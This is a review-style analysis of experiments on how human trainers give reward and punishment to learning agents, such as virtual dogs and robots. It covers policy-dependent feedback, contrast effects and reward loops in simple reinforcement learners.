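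Some separate evidence suggests that people value it when a learner keeps doing what it has got right. Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, had 243 people guide a scripted partner toward one target among 64 objects. The objects varied on six features, such as color and shape, each with two possible values. The teachers could respond to a choice only on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", coded from −2 to +2.

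For the first three turns, every partner made equivalent choices. The first choice shared no features with the target, the second had the right shape, and the third had the right shape and color. On the fourth turn the partner again got two features right, but which two depended on the group:

- One partner kept the right shape, which it had now chosen three times running, and found one new feature. The average rating was −0.27.
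- Another kept the right color, which it had chosen only once before, and found one new feature. The average rating was −0.93.
- A third dropped both and found two new features. The average rating was −1.32.

All three choices were equally close to the target and no closer than the one before, so neither closeness nor progress explains the difference. Sarin and Cushman think the teachers were trying to establish common ground with the learner before adding anything new. A dog trainer with the same attitude might reward a routine step because the dog has kept it up, which is almost the opposite of diminishing returns. But the comparison uses only one turn early in a short task, so it cannot show how long people continue to reward a learner for retaining what it knows.

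### Fatigue and the missing analysis of day 13

Boredom could explain why rewards fell at all, if not why they fell so little. The slider started at "doing nothing", so a trainer who no longer cared could save effort by moving it less. Exhaustion seems unlikely because the task was short, with at most 64 responses in 2b. Ho and colleagues also found slower declines, between 0.009 and 0.027 a day, among people who trained agents that learned from the feedback over ten days of up to ten steps each. If boredom were the only cause, those rewards should have fallen about as fast. But the comparison is loose, because those trainers used five buttons instead of a slider and their agents behaved differently.

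Punishment offers another check, because boredom should make it milder over time, while the advantage account predicts that it will become harsher. Ho and colleagues report only the total for the six-step loop at the end of each experiment, but this allows a rough estimate of the punishment. In Experiment 2a, the total was +0.67. Three correct steps at 0.65 each make 1.95, which leaves about −1.3 for the three steps through the garden and back. In Experiment 2b, the total was +0.19, and three correct steps at 0.43 each make 1.29, which leaves about −1.1.

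Punishment for the same detour was, if anything, slightly milder after seven perfect days than after two. In both cases it averaged a little less than a scolding per step. This doesn't support the idea that people punish a lapse more harshly when it is more unusual. It doesn't establish that the trainers were bored either, because the rewards had shrunk by a third but the punishments by perhaps a seventh. The last of the three steps also took the dog out of the garden, which some trainers may have wanted to reward.

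When Ho and colleagues showed people single moves by 24 different dogs, with no training history, the feedback for the same six-step loop added up to +1.20 on average, making it a positive reward cycle. The total was positive for 36 of 39 people. After eight days with one improving dog, it was positive for 24 of 37 trainers. By day 12 of the longer experiment, the average total was no longer distinguishable from zero (95 percent confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55). Diminishing rewards had removed most of the incentive to loop, but only after a week of perfect behavior, which a reward-maximizing dog would not have provided.

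Day 13 of Experiment 2b could have separated boredom from policy dependence, because the dog was making mistakes again after a week of perfect behavior. A bored trainer would keep drifting toward the middle of the slider, while a trainer who compared each step with the dog's recent behavior would start to reward correct steps more generously once a few mistakes had made correct steps less certain. Ho and colleagues do not analyze that day's feedback in the main text or the appendices. The result would have been hard to interpret anyway, since the trainer had at most six steps that day to notice the mistakes and respond.

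A second group of trainers, watching a dog that stayed mediocre for twelve days, would have been more useful. Without that group, the experiments have the same weakness as the Cobot data, in which progress increased with time, so the effects of the two on feedback can't be separated.

More recent work has not filled this gap. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method for learning from people's real-time ratings, proposes that evaluators reward an agent for "trying" early in training and later expect it to achieve something. To look for this shift, the researchers processed recordings of the agents' behavior with an image-recognition model and plotted them so that similar stretches lay close together. In two of the three games, similar stretches had received quite different ratings; in the third, Bowling, the pattern was less obvious. But the plot is colored by rating and doesn't show when people gave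 each one. Careless evaluators would produce the same scatter, and so would an image model that missed details the evaluators cared about.

### Can trainers see the policy they are supposed to track?

Ho and colleagues also checked how well trainers could judge the dog's policy by watching it. At the end of each game day, trainers rated the dog's current ability and, from day 2 on, its improvement since the day before. The researchers compared the ability ratings with 1 − ε and the improvement ratings with the change in ε.

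| Average correlation with the dog's true record | Ability | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2a, as reported in 2015 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Experiment 2a, as reported in 2019 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Experiment 2b (first five days) | 0.93 | 0.49 |

Trainers could score well on the ability ratings without watching the dog, because its performance went from very poor to perfect. With the published values of ε, a trainer who just moved the slider up by the same amount every day would reach a correlation of about 0.92 over the first seven days of 2a and 0.96 over the first five days of 2b. The trainers' strong results are therefore compatible both with careful observation and with an assumption that dogs improve with training.

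Improvement ratings are a better test of attention, because trainers could not use that assumption to guess which days brought the big changes. Correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 are clearly above zero, so trainers did notice something. Ho and colleagues suggest that judging improvement takes more observations than judging ability. An improvement is the difference between two uncertain estimates, so it is affected by the errors in both.

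The measure of improvement also had flaws. In 2a, the dog counted as improving when ε fell from 0.1 to 0 between days 5 and 6. But a dog with ε at 0.1 has about a two-in-three chance of walking the four steps home without a mistake, and in that case trainers would have seen no improvement. In 2b, each person's correlation for improvement was based on only four ratings, so one unusual rating could change it greatly.

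The drop from 0.85 to 0.44 for the same 37 people is harder to explain, and neither publication does so. The 2019 article averaged the correlations using the Fisher transformation, which stretches out high correlations before taking the mean. That should raise an average of mostly high correlations slightly, as it did for ability, rather than halve it. It is only a guess, but the two analyses may have treated day 8 differently. The dog plainly got worse that day, so including that large negative change would have made a high correlation much easier to achieve. Until someone reanalyzes the ratings, the lower figure is safer because it comes from the later analysis and resembles the result for 2b.

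The correct figure matters more for some forms of policy dependence than for others. A trainer can judge an action by its advantage with only a sense of how the dog behaves now. But rewarding improvement itself, as Knox, Fasel and Stone imagined, requires noticing how the dog's behavior has changed since yesterday, and people seem to be considerably worse at that.

### What observers see when an agent learns

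Training an agent also affects what people expect of it, because they assume their feedback helps. The scripted dog's trainers all thought it was responding to them. Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, avoided this problem by having people watch agents without training them. They first interviewed nine people who thought aloud while watching an agent learn to cross a frozen lake. They then ran a preregistered study in which 34 people watched two simulated robots. One learned to clean up dirt without breaking the furniture, and the other to push a box of medicine across a table.

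The researchers cut each robot's training into three clips, from early, middle and late in learning. After each clip, viewers estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned, and answered open questions about what it wanted, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. Viewers gave 816 written responses in total.

Viewers' estimates of progress rose from clip to clip, and Hilpert and colleagues say that the estimates closely followed the robots' actual progress, as measured by the rewards they collected. They base this on a graph and give no correlation. Viewers saw three clips of each robot in order and knew that it was learning, so we would again expect rising estimates even from someone who was hardly watching. The comparison between robots is more persuasive, because a general belief in progress would not produce it. Viewers thought that the cleaning robot was ahead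 early on and that the medicine robot was ahead later, and the robots' real learning curves crossed in the same way.

The written answers suggest that people think an agent has much more than a policy. Viewers described what the robots knew 253 times, such as where the furniture was or how hard to push, and said 43 times that a robot lacked knowledge. They attributed 90 decisions to planning or expected results and 49 to random or undirected trying. Some thought that a robot had divided the room into quadrants. If trainers think this way, they may judge an action against what they believe the agent knows rather than what it usually does. They could then scold a dog that "knows better" for a mistake it makes half the time, even though the mistake is unsurprising given its policy alone. Hilpert and colleagues collected no praise or punishment, so they could not test this.

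### Missing a change for the worse

Both the scripted dog and the robots got better, which is what people expect. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether users notice when an agent's policy gets worse after they have given it feedback. Their agent moved around a grid, collecting colored balls worth different numbers of points and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched it play, marked the actions they disagreed with, and said what it should have done instead. The system then chose, from a small set of ready-made policies, the one that best matched all their corrections so far.

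This feedback consisted of corrections rather than praise, but the next stage directly concerns how well people perceive a policy. After a warning that updates could make the agent worse, most participants chose whether to keep the new policy or go back to the old one. Of the 280 people in the analysis, 69 were in a control group that was only notified of the update and had no choice. The others saw the two policies play side by side. Of these, 62 saw them on the board where they had just given feedback, 76 on a random board, and 73 on a board the researchers picked because the two policies' scores differed most there.

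Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct if it kept the policy with the higher average score over 18 boards. When an update was harmful by this measure, people who saw the familiar board chose correctly 42.0 percent of the time, which is below chance. Those who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time (p = 0.0002). The two groups did about equally well with helpful updates.

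The researchers attribute much of this to people's habit of assuming that feedback helps. Part of it must also come from the difference between play on the familiar board and play overall. In the control group, updates improved the agent's play on the familiar board 74 percent of the time but its average play only 65 percent of the time, so some policies got better on that board while getting worse overall. People can judge the behavior in front of them fairly well, but they generalize from it too readily. When only play on the familiar board counted, people who had watched that board recognized helpful updates 89.8 percent of the time, against 77.7 percent for those who had seen the high-contrast board.

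The dog's trainers hardly faced this difficulty, because they could see nearly everything that mattered about its policy in four steps on nine tiles. In a larger task, a trainer may misjudge the agent's policy, and this can distort policy-dependent feedback. Suppose an agent has become less likely to take the right action in places the trainer hasn't seen lately. The advantage of that action has gone up, so the action should get more praise, but a trainer who assumes the agent has improved will give less.

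## The same action judged after bad, middling or good behavior

In the dog experiments that ran over many days, every trainer watched the same dog improve, so the effect of its progress could not be separated from the effect of time. MacGlashan and colleagues separated the two by showing trainers different earlier behavior, then having them all judge the same step at the same point in training. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether feedback depends on an agent's policy.

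### Three histories and one detour

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green tiles. The dog could behave in three ways:

- A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles to the yellow one.
- An "alright" dog went left, then up, then on to the yellow tile. It avoided the green but took longer than it had to.
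- A "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided the green.

The researchers told each trainer that earlier training had left the dog bad, alright or good at the task, and showed examples of each kind of behavior. After every step, the trainer responded with a slider that started in the middle, at "Do Nothing". One side had labels for praise and treats, the other for scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers coded the responses from −50 to 50.

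Training lasted three rounds, all from the same starting tile. In the first two, one group of trainers saw the bad route, a second saw the alright route and a third saw the good one. In the last round every dog took the alright route, whatever its trainer had done. MacGlashan and colleagues call the groups "improving", "steady" and "degrading", respectively.

The analysis covers only each trainer's response to the first step of the last round, when the dog turned left. All the trainers were then watching the same dog make the same move from the same tile, and they differed only in what they had seen and heard about it. Responses to later steps would be harder to interpret, because each further step along the detour gives all three groups the same new information about the dog.

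Judging the step in the same round also protects the comparison from drift in the trainers' standards, because drift would affect all three groups of dog trainers alike, as would ordinary fatigue. Such drift can be large. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves. The AI-generated ideas in the second wave scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first, but the rating of an unchanged human-written idea rose by 0.44 points, so the higher scores could not be taken as evidence that the AI's ideas had improved.

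| Group | Route in the first two rounds | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The three groups differed overall (p < 0.01). The improving group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both, after correction for multiple tests), but the steady and degrading groups did not differ significantly from each other.

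The effects are large. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the improving group's average response was about 1.2 standard deviations above the steady group's and 0.96 above the degrading group's. If the responses followed a bell curve, a random trainer from the improving group would respond more favorably than a random trainer from the steady group about 80 percent of the time, and than one from the degrading group about 75 percent of the time.

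The medians better show what a typical trainer did. On the slider Ho and colleagues used, praise and scolding were each halfway along their sides. If they were here too, praise was at 25 and scolding at −25, so the typical trainer in the improving group praised the left turn and the typical trainer in the steady group scolded it.

But trainers in the improving group disagreed. Half gave 24 or more, so for the mean to be as low as 9.8, the other half must have averaged about −4 or less. Some trainers therefore punished the dog even though it had just stopped walking through the green.

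### What each account predicted

| Group | Fixed reward | Strict label | Advantage | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | the same number for all | punishment | praise | mild praise |
| Steady | the same number for all | punishment | zero | punishment |
| Degrading | the same number for all | punishment | punishment | punishment |

The reward account does worst, because the means of the improving and steady groups were 28 points apart.

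A strict version of the label account fits the results better, because the left turn isn't part of the target route and two of the three groups punished it. But if trainers were only marking the step as wrong, the improving group should have punished it as hard as the others did. The evidence that it didn't is much stronger than the evidence that it praised the turn on average, and the case against strict labels needs only the first. To check for praise, MacGlashan and colleagues planned a one-sided test, which looks only for a positive average, and Z = 1.71 gives a p-value of about 0.04. A two-sided test would give about 0.09.

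The experiment doesn't rule out looser versions of the label account, including the one in which trainers accept a narrower range of behavior from a better dog. Ho and colleagues suggest that feedback could depend both on whether an action is correct and on how competent the teacher thinks the learner is. They use this idea to explain the "praise/criticism paradox", in which people who think a teacher knows their ability take praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. Praising a weak dog for a detour and scolding a capable dog for it would fit the same pattern. But a label that changes with the learner's competence is itself policy-dependent, so accepting this version means giving up the assumption that the experiment tested.

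The advantage account fits the results for the improving and degrading groups but not the steady group. It predicts feedback of about zero for a dog that repeats its usual detour, but the trainers gave −18.3, which was at least as harsh as their feedback to the dog that had got worse. The two-sided test indicates that the difference from zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

The degrading group's average of −10.8 doesn't fit the idea that trainers give advantages with a constant subtracted, so that a step with no advantage gets −18. If they did, that group should have averaged below −18, by an amount that depends on how much trainers minded the detour compared with the green tiles. With the garden example's values (10, 6 and 0), the detour's advantage is +6, 0 and −4 in the three groups. If a difference of 6 corresponds to 28 points on the slider, a difference of 4 corresponds to about 19,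 and the degrading group should have averaged around −37.

The prediction is less extreme if trainers cared much more about the green than about speed. With the detour worth 9 instead of 6, the expected average for the degrading group is about −21, which is close enough to −10.8 that chance could explain the gap in a study of this size. So the experiment doesn't rule out that feedback equals the advantage minus a constant. But the constant would have to shift feedback strongly toward punishment, whereas trainers in the other studies leaned toward praise. The Tetris players gave more praise than punishment, and people kept rewarding a perfect dog for a week.

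The prediction for the improving group also depends on an assumption about what the dog does next. In the first version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues assume that the agent already behaves perfectly everywhere else, but the bad dog had shown no sign of that. If it turned left and then walked through the green anyway, the turn would only have wasted time, so its advantage would be negative. Trainers who praised the turn probably recognized the start of the "alright" route from the examples. If so, they were judging the step by where they thought the dog was going, which is sensible, rather than against the policy they had watched for two rounds.

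### Why trainers punished the steady dog

One possible reason is that trainers were annoyed at a dog that ignored their feedback. The steady group isn't a neutral baseline, because only its trainers had judged the left turn before.

The steady group's earlier responses could settle this, but MacGlashan and colleagues report no responses from the first two rounds. In the first round, these trainers judged the same left turn before the dog had ignored anything. If they gave about −18 then too, they disapproved of the detour itself. If they started near zero and became harsher, the advantage account would look much better, because the first response would match its prediction and annoyance would explain the increase in harshness.

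Annoyance can't explain the praise in the improving group, whose dog had ignored its trainers too.

Trainers may instead have been rewarding the dog for listening, praising it when it followed their feedback and punishing it when it didn't. This would produce the pattern in all three groups. Someone who scolds a dog for crossing the green and then sees it turn left may think the scolding worked and praise the dog. The steady dog kept doing something its trainer had probably criticized, and the degrading dog abandoned a route its trainer had probably praised. Under the advantage account, the reason for the dog's change shouldn't matter, because a step has the same advantage whether the dog was responding to feedback or changed by accident. To separate the two explanations, researchers could let trainers watch recordings of the first two rounds and give feedback only in the last.

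People could also be comparing the step with both the target and the past. A trainer who punishes whatever falls short of the target, but makes an exception for progress, would praise the improving dog and punish the other two. This is close to successive approximation as MacGlashan and colleagues describe it, with punishment due once the improvement has been made. The steady dog had already improved, at least according to what its trainers heard about its earlier training, so it was due for punishment. Their description of good training practice therefore predicts the steady group's response better than the formula they chose to represent it, which gives zero.

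Trainers had good reason to keep the target in mind. The instructions asked for the fastest safe route, and the examples had shown it to everyone, so trainers in the steady group knew that "alright" behavior fell short even though their dog had never done better.

### A small study of a single step

Neither version of the paper states how many people took part. The published statistics allow a rough estimate. If we treat each Z as an ordinary t-value, which is the mean divided by its standard error, then

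n ≈ (Z × standard deviation / mean)²

This gives about 15 trainers in the improving group, 18 in the steady group and 20 in the degrading group. These inferred sizes could be off by several people, because the researchers used a test based on ranks, not averages. The steady group must have had at least about 13 people, since a smaller group could hardly produce a Z of −3.15 even if everyone in it had punished the dog.

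The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. With groups this small, the difference between the improving and steady groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations, and the difference between the improving and degrading groups from about 0.3 to 1.7. Small studies that reach significance also tend to overestimate effects, so a larger study would probably find an effect smaller than 1.2 standard deviations.

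The comparison between the steady and degrading groups is even less precise. Feedback in the degrading group averaged 7.5 points milder, but the uncertainty range runs from about 23 points milder to 8 points harsher. On average, trainers punished a dog that had got worse no more than one that had stayed the same, but a moderate difference in the expected direction could have gone undetected.

The first version of the paper calls the groups "bad", "alright" and "good" after their histories, but all its statistics match those in the published version, so there was only one experiment. The reported comparison covers one step of one task. Trainers responded to every step, but MacGlashan and colleagues report nothing about the rest of the last round, so we can't see whether the improving group kept praising the dog as it finished the detour. The comparison also depends on random assignment, which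 is standard in such experiments and was probably used here, but they write only that each user "was placed into" a group.

### What trainers saw and what they heard

Each group's description of the dog matched the behavior the group saw, so the experiment can't separate the effect of watching the dog from the effect of the description.

Outside the laboratory, an agent rarely comes with an accurate description of its ability. If the description caused most of the difference in feedback, trainers who have to form their own impression might adjust their feedback much less. Researchers could separate the effect of the description from that of the observed behavior by giving some trainers a false description, such as calling the dog good and then showing the bad route twice.

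Nobody seems to have run this experiment with a virtual dog, but psychologists ran a similar one with lecturers. In *Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance* (1985), 82 people watched three videotaped lectures by the same lecturer. The first two were good for some viewers and poor for others, and the third was the same average lecture for everyone. People who had seen the poor lectures rated the third higher than people who had seen the good ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, because the judgment moves away from what came before. The opposite effect, in which the judgment moves toward what came before, is called assimilation.

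The lecture study helps answer two doubts about the dog experiment. Its two groups differed in the lectures they had watched, so a history of behavior can shift ratings even when no experimenter says how able the person is. The lectures were also taped, which gave the lecturer no chance to follow or ignore the viewers' ratings, so annoyance at a stubborn learner or pleasure at an obedient one can't explain the result.

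The effect may not last long. In a second study, 71 people watched the same tapes but rated the third lecture from memory a day later, and the effect was weak and not statistically significant. The researchers were testing whether distorted memories caused the original effect, and concluded that such distortions were not enough to explain it. The immediate effect is the relevant one for a trainer who responds within seconds of each step.

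### Which history moves the rating

Comparing a group with a good history to a group with a poor one doesn't show which history caused the difference between them. Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, criticized the standard design for this kind of problem. They had 123 undergraduates rate an average lecture after two good lectures, after two poor ones, or with no other lectures. Half of the students had also rated the average lecture a week earlier.

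The standard comparison again suggested contrast. The other comparisons showed that poor lectures raised the average lecture's rating, which is contrast, but that good lectures did too, which is assimilation. Kravitz and Balzer also found problems with how the good lectures worked as a history, and that rating the average lecture a week earlier had its own effect. They recommended that researchers stop using the standard design.

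The dog experiment shows a similar imbalance. A bad history made a large difference, while a good one left trainers slightly milder than the steady group. Perhaps people excused one odd turn by a good dog, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The steady group is also a poor substitute for trainers with no history, because it had already judged the detour twice. A fourth group that saw only the last round would have shown whether the bad history made trainers kinder, the other histories made them harsher, or both.

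*Context effects in performance appraisals* (Bravo and Kravitz, 1996) also reports an imbalance. In this later study, 207 students read scripts of three instructors dealing with students, with a mixed set of scripts as the baseline. They rated an average instructor higher after poor instructors and lower after good ones (a contrast effect), and the poor instructors shifted the ratings more. The size of the shift depended on how variable the rater believed human nature to be, but not on the rater's cognitive ability.

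The students in that study judged the third instructor by comparison with the first two, although they had no reason to think that the third usually behaved like them. Dog trainers may do the same. Someone who has just watched one dog walk through the green might praise a detour by a different dog, even if they know nothing about the second dog's policy. If so, the feedback would depend on what the trainer saw recently, and it would track an agent's policy only because the trainer had just been watching that agent.

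The two explanations lead to much the same predictions when a person trains one agent from start to finish, but to different predictions when a trainer moves between agents. Under the advantage account, the feedback each agent gets should depend on that agent's own record, while under a simple contrast account, a trainer would praise a good agent more right after training a bad one. MacGlashan and colleagues could have tested this by changing the dog before the last round and telling the trainer it was a different dog.

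Their design also favored contrast. *A Theory of Contrast Effects in Performance Appraisal and Social Cognitive Judgments* (2014) lists five conditions that make contrast most likely: the performance is average, the person is unfamiliar, the judge has enough mental capacity to make the comparison, the history is uniform and the history is negative. The improving group saw an average route after two identical bad ones, in a task simple enough to leave plenty of attention free. An agent that is learning mixes good and bad actions and improves gradually rather than suddenly, so we should expect its trainers to shift their feedback less.

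Similar evidence comes from medical exams, where the stakes are real. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of research on practical exams for doctors and medical students, concludes that examiners tend to compare candidates instead of applying a fixed standard. They score a borderline candidate lower after seeing strong candidates than after seeing weak ones, and they are largely unaware of doing so. If dog trainers are equally unaware, asking them how they decide what feedback to give would not reveal the habit.

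However, *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* found no support for a contrast effect in data from a clinical exam, contrary to most earlier research. The researchers suggest that their examiners may have had a clearer idea of the expected level, or better scoring guidance, although the examiners still varied a great deal in their scoring. Clear criteria might also reduce policy dependence. The dog's trainers knew the task, but nobody told them what an "alright" step was worth.

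### Later citations and the missing replication

As of December 2026, the three-history experiment appears to have no published replication, with the same task or any other. Research on lecturers and examiners makes the experiment's main result more believable, but they were rating human performance and were not training a learner.

Later work often treats the result as settled. Bahrpeyma (2026) cites it as showing that trainers assess improvement relative to the learner's current behavior. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) goes further, arguing that the advantage is a good model of feedback because trainers respond positively to improvement and tend to respond negatively to decline. The experiment supports the premise about improvement, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A good model would also have to fit the feedback of trainers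 whose dog neither improved nor declined, and the advantage mispredicts that feedback.

The longer survey by Zhang and colleagues cites the same paper for diminishing returns. MacGlashan and colleagues discuss that pattern, but their experiment didn't measure it, because the step they analyzed was never a good one. They also trained a robot using their COACH algorithm, with a trainer who gradually reduced praise and matched it to the robot's progress. The trainer was a co-author who did this deliberately, so the demonstration doesn't show what untrained people do.

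The closest recent comparison is in an appendix to *Pref-GUIDE*, which uses recordings of 50 people rating agents in three games. For one of these people, *Pref-GUIDE* pairs eight short stretches of play in each game with the most similar stretches at least 100 steps away. It reports that behavior that looked nearly identical received very different ratings at different times. This kind of comparison fits the question because it holds the behavior roughly constant while the history varies.

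However, the researchers did not check whether the agent had improved between the two stretches, or whether the later rating was usually lower. *Pref-GUIDE* handles the inconsistency by comparing only ratings given within the same five seconds, and agents trained without that restriction performed noticeably worse. The restriction would help whether people's standards rose with the agent's ability or changed for some other reason. The recordings include the order of the ratings, so someone could extend the pairing to all 50 people and test whether similar behavior received lower ratings once the agent had improved at the game.

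## Feedback to agents that really learn from it

A scripted dog behaves the same way whatever its trainer does, so it can't show how people respond when their own feedback teaches a learner the wrong behavior. The Tetris agent that misbehaved when ignored reacted only to how often its trainer pressed a key. In three further experiments, Ho and colleagues had people train virtual learners that used every reward and punishment to choose their next steps. Some learners treated feedback as a label, while others tried to collect as much reward as possible, which could trap them in a loop.

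### How praise can keep a dog out of the house

Suppose a dog is on the garden path, one step from the house. Its trainer gives praise (+0.5) for a step toward the house, treats (+1) for going in and nothing (0) for a step back. Going in ends the day. The dog can go in for the treats now, or it can step back for nothing, step forward for +0.5 and still be able to go in for the treats.

A reward-maximizing learner's choice depends on its discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and with γ = 1 later rewards count in full. If the dog goes back and forth forever, the praise is worth

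0.5γ + 0.5γ³ + 0.5γ⁵ + … = 0.5γ / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor γ | Value of looping forever | Value of going in | What the dog does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | goes in |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | goes in |
| 0.45 | 0.28 | 1 | goes in |
| 0.9 | 2.37 | 1 | loops |

The loop earns more reward than punishment in every row, but the dog prefers it to the target behavior only when γ is above about 0.78. Ho and colleagues therefore define a positive reward cycle more strictly in their formal proof, as one that is worth more to the learner than the target behavior. They prove that if such a cycle exists, a trainer whose feedback never changes can't teach the target behavior to a reward-maximizing learner.

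With γ = 0.9, the trainer could break this loop by punishing the step back by more than 0.26, about half as much as a scolding, or by cutting the praise for the step forward to below 0.21. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would make that cut without planning to, because a looping dog always takes the step forward when it can, and an action it always takes has an advantage of zero.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) called this the "positive circuits problem" and explained why it should be common. Of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car out of a valley, 45 had given more reward than punishment in total. Knox and Stone modeled the feedback of each of the 19 people who had trained the car, and had new agents maximize the modeled feedback. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with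 γ = 0.99, 18 did. They watched agents trained on five of the models, and all five went in circles.

But these people had originally trained TAMER agents, which consider only the next piece of feedback, so they had never seen their praise backfire. If they had, they might have changed their feedback.

### Six learners, two kinds of dog and a child

Ho and colleagues tested this with 180 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in each of Experiments 3a, 3b and 3c. The trainers taught the path task from the scripted-dog experiments over ten game days, each of which ended when the learner reached the goal or took ten steps. They responded to every step with one of five buttons, which ranged from a shock to a biscuit in the dog experiments. They expected a bonus that depended on how well the learner later did alone.

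Each trainer got one of six learners:

- Two label learners worked out which target policy the trainer probably had in mind. One started with 2,592 equally likely policies. The other considered only the 398 that would be best if every tile were simply good, bad or neutral.
- Two "model-free" learners used Q-learning to find out by trial and error how much reward each step led to.
- Two "model-based" learners had a map of the garden and could replan the whole route as soon as the feedback changed.

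The model-free and model-based learners all maximized reward. One of each kind was "neutral" and started with a value of zero for every step. The other was "optimistic" and started with high values, which made it try steps it had not yet taken.

In Experiment 3a, the dog took the step it had learned 80 percent of the time and a random different step otherwise. In 3b it always took the learned step. Experiment 3c restored the random steps but replaced the dog with Alex, a four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom along a wood floor without tracking mud onto a white carpet. Trainers could scold or praise Alex mildly or strongly, but could not use shocks or biscuits.

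The researchers first checked that the task was teachable by running simulated teachers whose feedback never changed. One type of teacher punished steps backward or into the garden and gave a large reward only for entering the house from the path, and all six learners eventually learned the task from it. Another type rewarded every correct step and punished every wrong one, which worked well mainly for the label learners. So a trainer could teach any of the six learners without adjusting feedback to the learner's progress, if the fixed standard was the right one.

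### Which learners people could teach

People taught all the learners to stay on the path. In Experiments 3a and 3c, the share of time spent on the path did not differ significantly between learners, and in 3b the label learners were on the path almost all the time.

Getting the learner to finish was much harder. Ho and colleagues counted a day as a success if the learner reached the goal in fewer than seven steps. The layout allows only even numbers, so this meant four steps, the direct route, or six. Trainers succeeded with label learners far more often than with reward-maximizing ones in all three experiments (p < 0.001 for each), and the gap widened over the days. The researchers conclude that people in 3a could not teach the complete task to any of the reward-maximizing learners. These learners stayed on the path and collected praise without going into the house.

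Learners that were better at maximizing reward tended to do worse at the task. In 3a, trainers had less success with model-based learners than with model-free ones (p < 0.01), and less with optimistic learners than with neutral ones (p < 0.05). A model-based learner quickly finds a loop of actions that yields net positive reward, while a model-free one may settle into walking home before it discovers that it could get more reward by repeating the loop.

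### Rewards over the ten days

The researchers also analyzed the rewards for the three correct steps before the last one. The table shows the results on the scale from −1 to +1.

| | 3a: dog with random steps | 3b: dog without random steps | 3c: child with random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward per day | −0.009 | −0.027 | −0.010 |
| Extra reward for each step nearer the goal | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.057 |
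| Label learners compared with reward-maximizing ones | no significant difference | no significant difference overall | no significant difference |
| Model-based learners compared with model-free ones | +0.052 (p < 0.01) | +0.012 (p = 0.58) | no significant difference |

Rewards fell in all three experiments, but far too slowly to end a loop like the one described above. Even in 3b, the fitted reward for the first step of the path fell only from about 0.6 to about 0.35, and steps nearer the house received higher rewards.

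These experiments nearly provide the control group that the scripted-dog experiments lacked. Many reward-maximizing learners stayed mediocre at the whole task for ten days, while the label learners mastered it. If trainers cut rewards because the learner was getting better at the task, rewards should have fallen faster for the label learners. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference between learners in how fast rewards fell in any of the three experiments, as we would expect if time or boredom caused the decline.

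Still, the mediocre dogs shuttled along the path and kept taking the correct forward step, so that step became routine even though they never got home. Trainers who responded to how routine each step was would also have cut their rewards for both kinds of learner.

The difference between experiments is better evidence for policy dependence. Rewards fell about three times as fast in 3b, where the dog made no random steps, as in 3a and 3c, where one step in five departed from what the learner had learned. Diminishing returns would produce this difference, because a correct step never becomes fully routine while the learner keeps making random moves. The differences in slope are about four times their standard error, too large to be chance. But each experiment had its own participants, and a dog that never moves at random may be duller to watch, which could also make rewards fall faster.

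### Did trainers fail to adapt?

Ho and colleagues conclude that people do not adapt their feedback to a learner that exploits it. Trainers could see the dog going back and forth and stood to lose a bonus, yet they cut rewards no more for looping learners than for the others. The researchers take this as evidence that people use rewards and punishments to communicate, and keep doing so even when it doesn't work.

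In 3a, trainers gave model-based learners slightly more reward than model-free ones. The difference was 0.052, about a tenth of the gap between doing nothing and giving praise. Ho and colleagues interpret this as evidence that trainers understood little of the problem, because the extra reward went to the learners best able to exploit reward.

But policy-dependent feedback would also produce larger rewards for the weaker learner. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, trainers praise a correct step more when the dog usually gets it wrong. A trainer could therefore respond closely to the dog's current behavior without knowing how the dog learns. "Failing to adapt" would then mean only that the trainer didn't adapt to the dog's learning method.

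The data don't show which of these readings is right, partly because the analysis compares types of learner without accounting for how often each dog was taking the step in question. Model-based dogs did worse at the task overall, but if they were looping, they may have taken the correct forward steps just as reliably, in which case the advantage account predicts no extra reward. Feedback on the looping dog's mistakes, stepping back and not going in, would be more informative, but the analysis doesn't cover it.

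The trainer's feedback and the dog's behavior also affect each other. A trainer who praises every forward step generously makes looping more rewarding, so the dog loops more, which may in turn change how the trainer responds. Although the experimenters chose the learner's type, its behavior depended partly on the trainer. Sorting dogs by how badly they behaved would therefore also sort trainers by how they had been giving feedback.

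The pattern across experiments doesn't favor the policy-dependent reading either. Trainers in 3b had much less success with model-based dogs than with model-free ones (p < 0.001), yet the difference in reward was only 0.012. The effect could still be real, because the estimates from 3a and 3b are close enough to differ by chance. Label learners and reward-maximizing ones pose a bigger difficulty, because they differed most in performance, yet their rewards in 3a were almost identical (p = 0.86).

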